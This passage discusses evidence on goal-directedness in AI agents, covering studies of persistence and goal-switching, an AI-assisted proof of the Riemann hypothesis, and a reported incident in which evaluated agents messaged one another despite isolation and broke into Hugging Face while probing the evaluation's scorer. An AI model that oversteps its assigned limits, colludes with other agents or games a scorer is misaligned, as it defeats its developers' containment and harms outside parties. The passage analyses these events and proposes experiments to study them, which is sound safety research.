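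Everitt and colleagues measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt. If developers also trained a model to keep its answers short, a low score could mean that it was pursuing brevity instead. A high score would not show why the model pursued the prompt's goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that success at assigned tasks becomes a weaker sign of shared aims as systems improve, because a system with different aims may find it useful to appear helpful.

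Newer agents still give up early on some tasks. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to collect a set number of distinct items from software repositories, and a separate program checked the count. Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running GPT-5.4 completed many tasks that called for 50 items. When the target was 100, they succeeded in only three of nine attempts in each condition. An agent that can find 50 items could probably find more, so this looks like a lack of persistence, but the agent may also have lost track of what it had already submitted.

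Too much persistence can also be a problem. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a test in which participants could drop their current goal for a better one. On a scale of reluctance to switch, people averaged 3.17, Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.49 and GPT-5 4.55. GPT-5 also completed slightly fewer goals than people, averaging 36.7 compared with 38.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, once in each. Holding on to a goal like this is one part of goal-directedness, but a system that chose goals for their results would have switched more often.

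### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a test of Ngo's hope for AI that is much better at science than at gaining power. He listed proving the Riemann hypothesis as a task to which the argument about dangerous plans probably did not apply. In November 2026 an AI system helped to prove the hypothesis.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that people using AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems since September. On 6 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians regarded as a stepping stone to it. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts that day, according to The Next Web. Many came with proofs that a computer can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, so nobody can count AI's new theorems until someone has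 checked them.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis he had developed with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing computer-checkable proofs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program checks every step against basic rules of logic. Programmers have written versions of this core in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others. The day after the announcement, Lean specialists confirmed that the proof was correct. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), they also checked that it proved the right statement and relied on no extra assumptions. Alpöge himself does not yet understand all of its arguments.

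Techno-Science describes a collaboration of about six weeks in which Alpöge directed the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments. Claude's share of the work grew, and Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. On Anthropic's scale of automation, Claude's role sounds closer to leading the work than to doing it alone, since a person chose the problem and steered. The six weeks cover the whole collaboration, so we can't infer from them how long Claude could work without guidance.

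The news reports do not mention any attempt by Claude to acquire resources or resist control. Some people in the safety debate have counted this against the claim that difficult, original science requires a dangerous agent. It is good evidence for Ngo's judgement about this task, but weaker evidence about science in general, because Claude's employer supplied the computers and nobody had an interest in stopping the proof, so a power-seeking system had little to gain.

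Lean also makes the prover's goals nearly irrelevant to whether the theorem is true, because any proof that passes its check is valid. No such program can check a cancer treatment or a business plan, so a system's goals could still affect how far people should trust its answer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation went outside their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

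The incident shows that agents can pursue an assigned task, or a good score on it, well beyond the limits their developers intended. It also fits the idea of an instrumental goal, since information about the scorer would help an agent on almost any test. Everitt and colleagues had described excessive goal-directedness as a precondition for an AI to use unsafe means, and the agents in this incident went outside the test.

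But their behaviour has several possible explanations. The agents may have been pursuing the task people gave them and treating everything else as a means to it. Reinforcement learning may have given them a more lasting tendency to seek high scores, whatever the task. They may also have been continuing a familiar kind of story, since human writing contains many accounts of hackers who go too far. Only a lasting tendency to seek high scores would be a goal of the system's own in Ngo's sense, and the attack alone does not show which explanation is right.

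These agents could read one another's messages, so a few of them may have led the rest. Their number is therefore weaker evidence of a strong shared motive than it would be if 700 people had independently decided to attack the same company.

### How each side reads the evidence

Someone who agrees with Karnofsky can point out that Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis ended in a file for people to check, while the attack on Hugging Face required agents that could act on outside systems. On this reading, the ability to execute still separates the two cases, and people can get extraordinary answers without giving a system much freedom. But OpenAI had intended to confine its agents too, so a developer's intention to confine a system is not enough to keep it confined.

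Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Their search for ways to do well on a test led them to do it, and he expects strong searches to produce this kind of result. The proof does not count heavily against him, because he had already made an exception for mathematics in 2021. However, he was imagining a specialised theorem prover, and Claude is a general model. Claude applied its general ability to a proof without any reported harm, which is closer to what Ngo hoped for.

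The measurements matter more than either event to those who think agency comes in degrees. Agents from the same year stopped before collecting 100 items in a harmless task and went far beyond the limits of a security test. A single number for goal-directedness would hide this difference. Training may have rewarded persistence much more in one kind of task than in the other.

Dennett judges a description of a system by how well it predicts what the system will do next. "Wants a high score" predicts an interest in the scorer, but it would also have to predict behavior on other tasks to be better than a summary of one unusual week. "Helps the person it is working with" may predict well what the same company's chatbots do in ordinary conversations. Both descriptions could be good, each in its own range of situations.

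Kenton and colleagues' approach suggests an experiment. Developers could give copies of the agents the same task, tell them that the scorer's verdict no longer counts, and make sure they can confirm this. Agents whose only goal is the task should then stop investigating the scorer. If they continue even when it makes them worse at the task, their interest in the scorer probably comes from training. The developers could also reverse the test by dropping the task and keeping the score. They would have to run both versions many times and prevent the agents from communicating, so that one agent's decision could not spread to the rest.
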